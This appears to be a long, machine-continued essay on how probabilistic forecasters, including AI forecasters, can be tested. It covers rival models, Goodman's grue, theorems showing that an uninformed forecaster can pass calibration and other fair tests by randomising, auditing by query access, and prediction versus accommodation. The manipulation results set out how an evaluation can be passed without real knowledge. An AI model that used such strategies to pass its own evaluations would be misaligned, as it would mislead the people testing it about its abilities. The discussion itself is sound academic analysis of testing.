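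Collecting more data is a good answer to this argument. Without the overlap, the two models predict equally well with 25 days of data, and with 100 days the true model adds an error of only 0.01, compared with 0.04 for the false model. After 10,000 days, the false model can still predict better only if the real effect of pressure is smaller than 0.01. Most forecasters would say that the difference doesn't matter then, though it would matter to a physicist who wants to know whether pressure has any effect.

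The example also doesn't conflict with the theory of proper scores, under which nobody can expect to beat the true probabilities. A forecaster who knew the figure of 0.2 would beat both of the others. The true equation loses here because one of its numbers is badly estimated. Using the shorter equation doesn't commit anyone to a false belief either. The second forecaster may think that pressure probably matters and that 20 days are too few to show how much. She could do better still by multiplying her estimate of the effect by 0.44, which would add an error of only 0.022, although she would need a rough idea of the effect's size to choose that multiplier.

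This argument shows that a modest difference in forecasting error over a short record is weak evidence of which model is true. It is weaker as an argument that false models forecast better in the long run. The history of science has better examples of that. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, was good enough for navigation at sea long after astronomers had rejected it. Kepler's ellipses gave the paths of the planets almost perfectly, but, as Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they didn't explain why planets move that way and, unlike Newton's later laws, were no help with other problems.

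Testing a different kind of prediction did much more to discredit a navigator's version of Ptolemy's system than further observations of the earlier kind would have. In Ptolemy's system, Venus always stays roughly between the Earth and the Sun, so it should never look nearly full, but Galileo saw through a telescope that it sometimes does.

A good theory can also produce bad forecasts. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's mechanics. They kept the mechanics and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they tried the same solution and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Mercury's orbit remained unexplained until Einstein's general theory of relativity. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that observations only test assumptions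 in groups, so a failed forecast shows that at least one assumption is wrong but not which one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses both planets to show that scientists have no reliable rule for deciding which assumption to blame.

Still, a failed forecast is a reason to look for a fault somewhere. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) argues that a model that predicts badly is more likely to misrepresent the process behind the data. It makes an exception for models with the wrong causal structure, which can predict better even as their estimates get worse. Shmueli suggests using a purely predictive model, built without regard for theory, to get an idea of how predictable something is. If a theory's forecasts are much worse than that model's, the theory is probably missing something important.

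### Many models with the same record

The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that many different models often predict almost as well as the best one. If a statistician wants the best equation that uses only five of 30 variables, there are about 140,000 possible sets of five. Breiman (2001) says that many of them will usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. He illustrates this with three equations that each give a different account of which variables matter, and no variable appears in all three. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, from different random starting points, and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses tell very different stories about the same incident.

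Breiman used the Rashomon effect to argue against statisticians who took a well-fitting model as a description of nature's mechanism, since a model describing a different mechanism could fit just as well. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, agrees that the effect is real and attributes it to noise. Rudin's team once tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from dispatchers' typed notes and cable records going back to the 1880s, and no complicated method did better than a simple one. Rudin expects fewer equally good models when the right answer isn't random, as in detecting whether a photograph contains a chair.

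"About the same error" also allows small differences, so more data will separate many of Breiman's rival models if the environment stays the same for long enough to collect it. If one model's squared error really is 1% higher than another's, and both give normal distributions with the right variance, their average log scores differ by about 0.005. That is almost no evidence after 100 new cases, but it typically amounts to a likelihood ratio of about 145 after 1,000 cases and more than 20,000 after 2,000.

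Asking for longer forecasts is a less reliable test when errors are averaged than it was in cumulative Connect-4. In *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026), Albini, Mishra and colleagues trained networks of 19 designs on 11 datasets and kept every model whose error was within 5% of the best. For Bitcoin, 173 models qualified. In one example, 75 of them predicted that the price would rise over the following week and 98 that it would fall. They also prove that averaging the error over a longer forecast puts a looser limit on the error in each part of it. With squared error, the largest possible gap between two qualifying models' forecasts for any one day grows with the square root of the number of days each forecast covers, because the average limits only the total error and nearly all of that could fall on one day. A longer sequence was a harder test in Connect-4 because a single illegal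 move spoiled it, whereas an average lets a model make up for a bad day with several good ones.

These models at least give different forecasts for next week. Philosophers have also worried about rival models that agree on everything observed so far, since some rival will remain however much is observed. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point rules out infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others. Worrall (2011), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, accepts that one can always construct a rival that fits the existing data, but sees no reason to think the data support it equally well. One reason to agree is that a curve drawn through the points afterwards did not forecast any of them.

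The American philosopher Nelson Goodman devised a rival to the hypothesis that all emeralds are green, and it would have predicted every observation so far just as well. A thing is "grue" if it is examined before 2030 and is green, or is not examined before 2030 and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so is also grue. A forecaster who has always believed that all emeralds are grue expects the first new emerald of 2030 to be blue, but her record so far is as perfect as that of a forecaster who has always believed that they are all green.

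The date in the definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject the word, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before 2030 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would define a green thing as one that is grue if examined before 2030 and bleen otherwise, so their definition of "green" would mention a date. Goodman favored "green" because people have used it successfully in many past predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". That describes how we choose, but it doesn't show that the choice leads to the truth. Norton (2003), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that the perfect symmetry between the two pairs of words removes what was supposed to be new in the riddle. That leaves the old problem that past patterns can continue in many ways.

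The old problem is serious for anyone testing a forecaster. No amount of data from before 2030 can show whether emeralds are green or grue, and afterwards a doubter can pick a later date. The difference matters, because the two forecasters disagree about the colour of a stone. If the forecaster is a program, a tester can at least enter a date in 2031 and see which rule it follows. But to conclude that the rule will be right, she has to assume something about emeralds that no forecasting record contains. In practice everybody makes such assumptions. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, dismisses the claim that evidence can never single out one theory as "little more than speculation" based on an inadequate account of how people reason from evidence.

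Other rival models would never make different predictions about any observation. Newton believed that the universe as a whole is at rest, but his laws give exactly the same predictions if it is drifting at a constant speed in some direction. Longer tests and more data therefore can't show which version is right. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen holds that science should aim only for theories that are right about everything observable, and either version of Newton's theory meets that standard. The standard is sound for anyone who wants accuracy about what happened or would have happened. But it gives up the third sense of accuracy, a match between the model's workings and the world's, because at most one of the two versions can be true.

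Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin reply that such ties may be temporary, because new instruments and new background knowledge change what people can observe. This seems right for most cases that matter to a tester, including causal models that agree on everything observed so far but predict different effects from an action. The urn that gains a ball after every draw and the coin of unknown bias give the same forecasts while people record only the results, but they stop being equivalent once someone can look inside the urn.

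## Whether a forecaster who knows nothing can pass the test

Dawid's principle lets a tester use only the issued forecasts and the outcomes. Economists and mathematicians have since proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the environment can pass almost any pass-or-fail test of this kind with high probability, whatever the outcomes, by choosing her forecasts at random in a suitable way. They call such a test manipulable. Passing one may therefore be poor evidence of an accurate model. This is the most serious theoretical objection to the first view, although the theorems rest on assumptions that many real tests don't satisfy.

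### An adversary who contradicts every forecast

Suppose an adversary sees each day's forecast, then makes it rain if the stated probability is below 0.5 and keeps the day dry otherwise. It then rains on every day with a forecast below 0.5 and on no other day, so each forecast is wrong by at least 0.5. Oakes and Dawid used arguments of this kind in 1985 to show that no fixed forecasting rule is calibrated on every possible sequence.

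If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the adversary can work out a sequence that defeats it in advance, without reacting to the forecasts. Take the program that gives rain a probability of (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *r* wet days in *n*. Its first forecast is 0.5, so the adversary makes the first day dry. The next forecast is 1/3, so he makes the second day wet, which brings the forecast back to 0.5. If he keeps alternating dry and wet days, the forecast is always 0.5 on odd days and lower on even days (1/3, 2/5, 3/7, 4/9 and so on). The program's average forecast approaches the frequency of rain, but it never rains on a day when the forecast is 0.5.

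### How random choices restore calibration

In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can pass the test despite the adversary by randomising her forecasts, provided that the adversary has to choose the weather before she draws her forecast. In 1999 Foster published a method that requires her to know very little.

She allows herself eleven forecasts, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For each one, she keeps a running total of how far the number of wet days has exceeded or fallen short of the number her forecasts implied. It can't have rained too rarely on the days when she said 0, or too often on the days when she said 1. So either some total is zero, and she uses that forecast, or two neighbouring forecasts exist where it has rained too often on the days she gave the lower one and too rarely on the days she gave the higher one.

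Suppose these are 0.4 and 0.5, and both totals are off by five days. She tosses a fair coin to choose between them. If the day is wet, choosing 0.4 adds 0.6 to its error, while choosing 0.5 takes 0.5 off its error. If the day is dry, choosing 0.4 takes 0.4 off its error, while choosing 0.5 adds 0.5. Either way, the combined error grows by only 0.05 on average. If the totals are off by different amounts, she uses a biased coin. She knows no meteorology, yet in the long run her forecasts are calibrated to within roughly the spacing between them, which she can make as small as she likes.

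Calibration over all days is a weak test, but Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra extended the result in 2003 to any countable collection of rules for selecting days. Foster and Vohra point out in *Calibration* (2011) that such a collection can include every rule a computer could apply, so the result covers the demanding set of tests Dawid proposed in 1985.

The stronger result undermines the test less than it seems to, because a forecaster has to learn in order to pass so many tests. If a computer could calculate the real chance of rain each day from the past weather, her forecasts must eventually come close to that chance, even if she knew nothing at the start. Two computable forecasters who pass all of Dawid's tests must come to agree for much the same reason.

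### Why an ignorant forecaster can pass any fair test

A forecaster who has to pass only one test may not need to learn anything. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni proved this for every test that ends after a fixed number of days and is fair to forecasters who know the truth. A test is fair in this sense if a forecaster who issues the right probabilities passes with a probability of at least, say, 95%, whatever joint distribution generates the weather. For any such test, a forecaster can choose forecasts at random in a way that gives at least that probability of passing on every possible sequence of weather.

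The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and an opponent called Nature. Nature picks a sequence of weather, the forecaster picks a forecasting system, and both may choose at random. The forecaster wins if she passes the test.

Suppose first that Nature has to announce its probability of picking each sequence. Those probabilities are a joint distribution over sequences, which the forecaster can use to make her forecasts. Her forecasts are then the right probabilities, so the tester's guarantee means she passes at least 95% of the time.

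The second step uses the minimax theorem, which applies to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If a player can secure a given average result whenever she knows the probabilities of her opponent's moves, she also has a random strategy that secures it without knowing them. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who knows those probabilities can at least break even on average, and a player who doesn't can break even by choosing each option a third of the time. The forecaster therefore has a random strategy that passes at least 95% of the time, whatever sequence Nature produces.

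So an ignorant forecaster can pass because the test is guaranteed not to fail honest experts. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this if the tester draws it at random from a list of fair tests and the forecaster knows the list and the odds. Drawing a test and then running it is also a fair test, so the theorem applies to it. But no single strategy manipulates all fair tests, so a forecaster who has no idea what the tester will do isn't guaranteed to pass.

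In 2005 Vovk and Shafer gave a version for betting tests that is easier to picture. Suppose a gambler announces how many tickets he would buy at each price, and the number changes smoothly with the price. If he would buy 10 × (0.7 − *p*) tickets at a price of *p* pounds, the forecaster says 0.7 and he buys none. If he would buy tickets at any price below £1, she says 1, and he pays £1 each for tickets that can't pay out more than £1. Either way he makes no profit. If his orders jump from buying to selling at some price, she randomises between a forecast below that price and one above it.

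In this version the forecaster takes her opinions from the gambler, which shows that all these theorems assume the test uses no information she lacks. Suppose the gambler owns a barometer, and the forecaster must speak without knowing its reading or what he will order. If falling pressure makes rain more likely but follows no pattern, her probability of giving any particular forecast must be the same on days of falling pressure as on other days, and no random choice can make her calibrated on both. A tester with better information than the forecaster can therefore still expose her using only the forecasts she issued.

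Eran Shmaya proved in 2008 that a tester without such an advantage can't prevent manipulation even with an infinite record. This holds for any test that uses only the issued forecasts and outcomes and is fair in the same sense. The minimax theorem no longer applies directly, so Shmaya used a theorem about infinite games. Sandroni and Shmaya note in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (2013) that the result does not cover some tests whose construction requires the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that lets mathematicians make infinitely many choices without giving a rule for them. Those tests are too irregular to be used in practice.

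### Tests that use forecasts nobody issued

A tester can do better by demanding the whole forecasting system in advance, including its forecasts for histories that will never occur. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg proved in 2006 that some tests of this kind resist manipulation, but their proof assumed the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. In *A Nonmanipulable Test* (2009), Olszewski and Sandroni removed the need for that assumption by constructing what they call the global category test.

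The tester starts with an infinite list of sequences, such as all those in which the rain eventually stops for good. For the first sequence, she chooses a number of days large enough that the forecaster's theory gives a probability of at most 1/4 to the weather matching the sequence for that long and later departing from it. For the second sequence the limit is 1/8, for the third 1/16, and so on. These limits add up to 1/2, so the theory gives a probability of at most 1/2 to this happening with any sequence on the list. The tester then repeats the procedure with limits that add up to 1/4, then 1/8, and so on. A forecaster fails only if, under every set of limits, the weather matches some listed sequence for the required number of days and later departs from it. The forecaster's theory gives that a probability of zero, so the test is fair.

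To distinguish a temporary match from a permanent one, the test uses forecasts that nobody issued. Suppose the first 20 days are dry and then it rains. The issued forecasts show how probable the theory made 20 dry days, but not how much of that probability came from the possibility that it would never rain. That depends on what the forecaster would have said if the dry spell had continued.

Randomising doesn't protect an ignorant forecaster from this test. However she randomises her choice of theory, there are sequences on which she is certain to fail, and in one mathematical sense they make up nearly all sequences. But a set of sequences can be "nearly all" in this sense and still have probability zero. For example, the sequences in which the frequency of wet days swings for ever between almost 0 and almost 1 are also "nearly all" sequences, yet tosses of a fair coin have zero probability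 of producing one. Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that the test is likely to catch an uninformed forecaster or that a theory that passes must be close to the truth. They also report that for any fair test and any finite list of processes that might generate the data, a forecaster can randomise so that she is almost certain to pass, whichever process generates them.

The global category test therefore shows that not all fair tests are manipulable, but it gives a practical tester little reason to abandon Dawid's principle. A modified version can fail a forecaster after finitely many days, but Foster and Vohra warn that tests that reject in finite time may take an extremely large number of days to fail an ignorant forecaster.

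If the process is assumed to be exchangeable, the tester can work out the unissued forecasts and have their protection without asking for them. A process is exchangeable if the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on the order of its wet and dry days, as in de Finetti's theory of the coin. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.5 on the first evening and 1/3 after a dry first day. She has given "dry, then rain" a probability of 1/6, so exchangeability requires her to give "rain, then dry" 1/6 too. The tester can infer that she would have said 2/3 after a wet first day, though she never issued that forecast.

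Sandroni and Shmaya prove that if a theory is exchangeable, its forecasts over an infinite record reveal the whole theory, including the odds it initially gave to each possible bias of the coin. The long-run frequency of rain reveals the actual bias. The tester can then apply the global category test to those odds and that bias, and nobody can manipulate the result. This requires both exchangeability and an infinite record. If the record is finite, however long, every fair test of exchangeable forecasts is manipulable.

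### What the theorems mean for ordinary tests

The theorems are about someone who knows the test and sets out to pass it, which most bad forecasters don't do. Foster and Vohra quote psychologist Philip Tetlock's findings on experts' ten-year forecasts from between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave a probability of 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, while pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. Both groups could have passed a calibration test by randomising, but they apparently said what they thought and failed. Calibration was therefore informative about these forecasters, even though forecasters can manipulate it.

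Passing the test is less informative when the forecaster has a reason to cheat. Olszewski and Sandroni imagine a tester who pays a reward for a theory and charges a larger penalty if the theory fails. Suppose the reward is £100, the penalty is £1,000, and the test wrongly fails the truth 5% of the time. An informed expert expects to make at least £50. If the test is manipulable, an ignorant forecaster can guarantee the same expected profit, so both accept the offer and their acceptance doesn't help the tester tell them apart. If the test isn't manipulable, the ignorant forecaster could lose about £900 in the worst case. This deters her only if she judges the offer by its worst case, which is very pessimistic.

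An informed forecaster can also pass a pass-or-fail test while withholding some of what she knows. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, give an example in which each day's weather has an 80% chance of matching the previous day's. An honest expert gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. An expert who wants to be vaguer can say 60% or 40% instead. For example, she can say 60% on a mix of days, two thirds of which have a real chance of 80% and one third a real chance of 20%. The average chance on those days is 60%, so she is calibrated. Jain and Perchet prove that, for a large class of processes, an expert can pass a long-run calibration test with any forecasts she could produce by blending the honest ones in this way.

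The Brier score does reflect the lost information. The honest expert averages 0.16 and the vague one 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 0.5. Randomising doesn't help under this score. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 0.4 and 0.6 has an expected Brier score 0.01 worse than if she says 0.5, whatever the outcome.

Foster and Vohra point out that a tester who doesn't know how predictable the environment is can't set a fair pass mark for a proper score. The tester can use the score to catch an ignorant forecaster when somebody better informed has forecast the same events.

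### Competing against an informed rival

If one forecaster knows the right probabilities, comparing log scores will usually identify her. By Ville's inequality, there is at most a 5% chance that a rival's forecasts will ever give the record 20 times the probability that hers do. On each day when their forecasts differ by at least 0.1, her log score is better by at least 0.02 on average. Over 500 such days, the expected gap is at least 10, and a gap of 10 is a likelihood ratio of about 22,000 in her favor. The rival can avoid falling behind only by issuing nearly the same forecasts.

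Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved a theorem of this kind in 2008. As Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) summarise it in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, if one expert knows the true process and the other is uninformed, either the test identifies the informed expert or the two experts' forecasts are close. The test needs only a number of days fixed in advance, and it uses only forecasts that the experts issued. Kavaler and Smorodinsky also show that comparing likelihoods is essentially the only method that satisfies three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the result doesn't depend on the experts' names.

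Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a different comparison in the same year, called cross-calibration. The tester groups the days by the pair of forecasts the two experts gave. In the town with the barometer, forecaster A always says 0.5 and is perfectly calibrated. But it rains on 90% of the days when B says 0.9, so A fails and B passes. An expert with the right probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever her rivals do. If such an expert is present, an ignorant one has a chance of passing only for a set of processes that is "small" in the same mathematical sense as in the global category test.

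These results all require an informed expert, and comparing forecasts doesn't show whether there is one. In Kavaler and Smorodinsky's example, a fair coin decides whether it rains, and one forecaster always gives a 60% chance of rain while another always gives 10%. If it rains on ten of the first 20 days, the likelihood ratio favours the first forecaster by about 18,000 to 1, even though the correct forecast is 50%. Olszewski and Sandroni proved in a separate 2009 paper that if a comparative test is meant to select only experts who know the truth, two experts who know nothing can each pass it independently, however the data turn out. A forecaster who can predict what her rival will say can also match the rival's score without knowing anything about the weather.

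Competition can still discourage an ignorant forecaster who doesn't know how good her rival is. *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016) proposes paying each expert the amount by which her Brier score beats her rival's, plus a small bonus. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 and an ignorant expert thinks the chance of rain could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. An informed expert expects to receive at least 0.1, since no rival can expect a better score than someone who forecasts the true probability. The ignorant expert's safest forecast is 0.5. If the real chance is 0.9 and her rival knows it, she expects to lose 0.16 on the comparison, a net loss of 0.06 after the bonus. The scheme works with a single day's forecast. But like the earlier contract, it relies on ignorant experts judging the offer by its worst case, and two experts who agree to issue identical forecasts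 always collect their bonuses.

### When cheating requires too much computation

The minimax theorem guarantees that a strategy exists, but finding it may take an infeasible amount of computation. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) constructs a test that exploits this. The test treats the sequence of wet and dry days as a code for a number followed by its prime factors, such as 15 followed by 5 and 3. A forecaster fails only if the correct factors appear and her forecasts, once the number was known, gave them a probability below some threshold, say 5%.

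The test is fair because each number has only one set of prime factors. If the right forecasts give those factors a probability below 5%, they will appear less than 5% of the time. But an ignorant forecaster has to allow for any number being followed by its correct factors. To guarantee herself some chance of passing, she has to give the correct factors a probability of at least 5% whenever she sees a number. Anyone could then factor a number by drawing 100 random continuations from her forecasts and checking each by multiplication, which would miss the right answer less than 1% of the time. So anyone who could manipulate the test efficiently could also factor numbers efficiently.

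Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and events in late 2026 gave people new reasons to doubt it. On 25 November, The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported that there was no public confirmation that OpenAI or Anthropic had an efficient factoring algorithm. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement does not name any affected algorithm, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Nobody has publicly refuted the factoring test's assumption that factoring is hard, but the assumption is less certain than it seemed in 2006.

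Fortnow and Vohra's other test relies on a safer assumption. A forecaster who could pass it while knowing nothing could also solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. An efficient method for solving all these problems would also break the newer post-quantum encryption standards, which the two companies say their findings don't affect.

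Neither test resembles anything a weather service would use, and limits on computation don't stop an ignorant forecaster from passing the tests that people do use. The method with eleven running totals needs almost no computation. *Expressible Inspections* (2013) reports that for every calibration test, researchers have found a manipulating strategy that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the record. Chung, Lui and Pass, in *Can theories be tested?*, also prove an impossibility theorem for their most basic kind of test when Nature is a polynomial-time algorithm. The factoring test probably avoids these results because the correct forecasts are hard to calculate from the history, even though the sequence is easy to generate by choosing the primes first. Some environments have that property, but there is little reason to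 think the weather does.

### How much of the predictor a tester may inspect

Computer scientists have also asked what a tester with limited computing power can detect. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts each patient's chance of surviving five years. The board receives patients' files with either their actual outcomes or outcomes simulated from the program's probabilities. The program passes if no auditor in a specified class can tell the two apart much better than chance.

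A program can meet this standard even if its probabilities differ from the true ones. Suppose half of the patients are already certain to survive and the rest are certain to die, but no feasible calculation could tell the two groups apart. A program that gives every patient a 0.5 probability of survival then passes. Dawid would find this acceptable, but someone who wants to know how the disease actually works would not.

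Dwork and colleagues define four levels of access:

- The board sees only the files and outcomes.
- It also sees the program's prediction for each patient in the sample.
- It may ask for predictions about any other patients, including invented ones.
- It may read the program's code.

The second level is close to Dawid's weak prequential principle, and the third also covers forecasts that the program never issued. At the first two levels, a program moderately larger than the auditors can pass. A size proportional to *s*/ε² is enough, where *s* is the size of the largest auditor and ε is the permitted advantage. At the third level, the program produced by the general construction grows much faster as ε shrinks. Its size is roughly *s* times a power of the number of permitted questions, with an exponent proportional to 1/ε². Dwork and colleagues prove, under assumptions about which problems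 are computationally hard, that programs at the top two levels must sometimes be much larger than the auditors.

A program that satisfies every auditor who sees only its past predictions may fail when auditors can also query it. This is a more practical reason to look beyond the issued forecasts than the global category test gives. Dwork and colleagues conclude that when courts use programs to predict risk, auditors should be able to query the programs as well as examine their past predictions.

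### Testing whether an expert can learn

Most of the theorems assume that an expert already knows the right probabilities. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, instead define an expert as someone who can find out more. In their model, a tester pays a fee to anyone who accepts a contract. That person then names the outcome she considers least likely and pays a penalty if it occurs.

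In their main example, a treatment either succeeds with probability 3/4 or fails with probability 3/4, and nobody knows which. An expert can run a pilot study that points to the right answer three quarters of the time, but a charlatan can't. Suppose, using invented amounts, that the fee is £7.50, the penalty is £16 and the study costs £1. A charlatan who thinks the two possibilities equally likely sees a 1/2 chance of paying the penalty, so he expects to lose 50p and refuses. An expert with the same opinion runs the study and names the outcome it points against. Her chance of paying the penalty is 3/8, which is an expected payment of £6, so she expects to make 50p after paying for the study. Any expert can expect to make at least this much by running the study, whatever she believed beforehand.

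However, a charlatan who is certain that the treatment usually succeeds will name failure, expect to pay £4, and accept. The contract therefore screens out some people who know they are ignorant, but not those who are overconfident. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that any contract acceptable to every expert is also acceptable to charlatans with certain beliefs, and that if the experts can't learn anything new, it is acceptable to every charlatan.

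### What would settle the dispute

Both sides accept the theorems. They disagree partly about what a test is for, and no further theorem can settle that. Vovk and Shafer called their 2005 paper *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, and if "good" means able to withstand a tester's bets, the theorems are welcome news for forecasters. Olszewski and Sandroni's tester wants to know whether the forecaster has information that the tester lacks. A test that a strategic forecaster who knows nothing is sure to pass is of little use for that purpose.

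Experiments could settle how much manipulation matters in practice. A researcher could simulate an environment whose probabilities she knows, publish a set of standard tests, train forecasting programs only to pass them, and then compare the programs' forecasts with the true probabilities. A program can remain ignorant and still pass if the only test is calibration over all days. But if the tests included thousands of selection rules and a range of betting strategies, a program might have to learn the environment to pass within a reasonable time. If small programs still passed with forecasts far from the true probabilities, testers would have strong grounds for insisting on informed rivals, private information or the right to question the program.

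## Whether the forecast must come before the outcome

The theorems about manipulation all assume that the forecast comes before the outcome. A forecaster who speaks afterwards doesn't need to make random choices, because she can report what happened and get a perfect score. Yet scientists often support a theory with facts they already had when they devised it, which philosophers call accommodation. Developers of AI forecasters also often test them on past events. The value of such tests depends on whether, and why, a successful prediction is better evidence than an equally good fit to known facts.

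### Dates, and what the theorist used

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance, and so must be true. Karl Popper later counted only risky predictions in a theory's favour, meaning those we would expect to fail if we didn't know the theory, but he denied that any success makes a theory probable. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". Keynes argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, and that only this reason gives the hypothesis extra support.

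Many Bayesians agree with Mill and Keynes. Under Bayes's theorem, the more probable a theory makes the evidence, the more the evidence supports the theory. A theory that gives a storm a probability of 0.9 does so whether someone wrote the theory down before the storm or after it.

Judging evidence by dates alone also has odd results. Astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with general relativity. If timing mattered in itself, the same measurements would have been better evidence for the theory had astronomers made them after Einstein published it. Elie Zahar and John Worrall therefore proposed that a fact's support for a theory depends on whether the theorist used the fact to build it. Einstein did not use Mercury's orbit, so on their account it counts as much as a new discovery would.

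Facts that a theorist used to form a hypothesis can still be excellent evidence for it. In *Reply to Hudson*, Howson (2007) imagines emptying an urn, counting *r* white balls and *s* black ones, and concluding that the proportion of white balls was *r*/(*r* + *s*). The count that led to this hypothesis also proves it.

Howson's calculation for theories with an adjustable constant shows what is right in Worrall's idea. Suppose two theories each start with a probability of 10%, and an observation has a probability of 20% before anyone makes it. The first theory entails the observation. The second has a constant that can be set to fit any result, so the observation is no more or less likely if that theory is true. After the observation, Bayes's theorem raises the first theory's probability to 0.1/0.2 = 50%, while the second, with its constant now fixed, stays at 10%. The calculation doesn't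 include dates, so the first theory would gain just as much from an old observation. If the first theory had started at 1%, it would have risen only to 5% and would still be less probable than the second.

Worrall's example is the wave theory of light. Physicists can use the bright and dark fringes from a sodium lamp to calculate the wavelength of sodium light. The fringes are good evidence for that wavelength if light is a wave, but they are little evidence that light is a wave. If a second experiment gives the result that the theory predicts from that wavelength, it supports both the wavelength and the theory.

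### Maher's coin tosses

The best-known argument that predicting in advance matters is a thought experiment in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988). One person watches 99 tosses of a normal-looking coin, writes down the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person writes down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be correct. The people Maher asked gave heads on the last toss a probability of about one half in the first case and nearly one in the second.

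Howson gives a Bayesian calculation that agrees with them. Suppose the chance that a person can foresee coin tosses perfectly is one in a billion, and that anyone who can't is guessing. A guesser has a 1 in 2⁹⁹ chance of getting 99 tosses right, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. After 99 correct predictions, foresight is therefore about 600 billion billion times more probable than luck. Copying down 99 results is equally easy with or without foresight, so for someone who recorded the tosses after watching them, the chance of foresight is still one in a billion and the probability of heads is 0.5000000005. The probability that the next prediction is right is 0.5005 after 20 correct predictions, 0.76 after 30 and 0.9995 after 40.

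In this example the timing is evidence about the person's method. Maher accepts that if we already knew the method was perfect, or that it was guesswork, it would normally make no difference whether the person had seen the first 99 tosses. Worrall argues in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* that Maher has therefore not shown that the order of events matters in any scientifically significant way. However, Roger White argued in 2003 that scientists may not fully know how reliable their own methods are, so even a well-informed scientist can learn from a successful prediction.

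The calculation also assumes that nobody chose the predictor from among many because it succeeded. Howson points out that if enough computers each print a different sequence, one of them is certain to match the coin. For 30 tosses, about a billion computers would be enough. Someone who saw only the matching computer's record would think it could predict the tosses, so a tester needs to know how many forecasters tried.

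Marc Lange changed the example so that the 99 tosses alternate between tails and heads. The person who watched and the person who predicted then seem about equally likely to be right about the next toss, because the pattern is obvious from the data. Lange thinks predicting an apparently random sequence is impressive because it suggests that the tosses are connected in a way we haven't noticed.

Maher's historical example is Dmitri Mendeleev's periodic table. In 1871 Mendeleev arranged the 62 known elements in a repeating pattern and described three missing elements that would fill gaps in it. Chemists were sceptical until others found two of the three. The Royal Society gave him a medal in 1882, four years before anyone found the third. Maher argues that an increase from 62 elements fitting the pattern to 64 is too small to explain chemists' new confidence, so they must have been impressed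 that Mendeleev had predicted the two new ones.

But the 62 elements were a different kind of evidence from the two new ones, because Mendeleev had used the 62 to find the pattern, while the new ones could have contradicted it. Howson adds that chemists could read Mendeleev's theory, whereas nobody knows how the person in the coin example makes predictions. The theory implied the new elements' properties regardless of when they were found, and no rival theory explained those properties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Brush concluded that the timing helped Mendeleev but not general relativity, while Eric Scerri and Worrall dispute what he says about Mendeleev.

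### Fitting the noise

In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave a more practical reason to prefer predictions. A theorist who already has the data may fit the noise in it. Suppose 20 measurements scatter around a straight line with a noise variance of 1. One scientist fits a straight line, which has two adjustable constants, and another fits a flexible curve with ten. A least-squares fit with *k* constants has an average squared error of 1 − *k*/20 on the measurements used to fit it and 1 + *k*/20 on new measurements at the same places.

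| | Constants | Error on the 20 old points | Error on 20 new points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Flexible curve | 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The curve fits the known facts much better than the line but forecasts worse. Hirotugu Akaike showed in 1973 how to correct for this without new data, by adding the number of constants in the fitted model to its total log score. Apart from a term that is the same for both models, the total here is half the sum of the squared errors, which is 9 for the line and 5 for the curve. Adding 2 constants for the line and 10 for the curve gives 11 and 15, which are also the totals to expect on the 20 new points.

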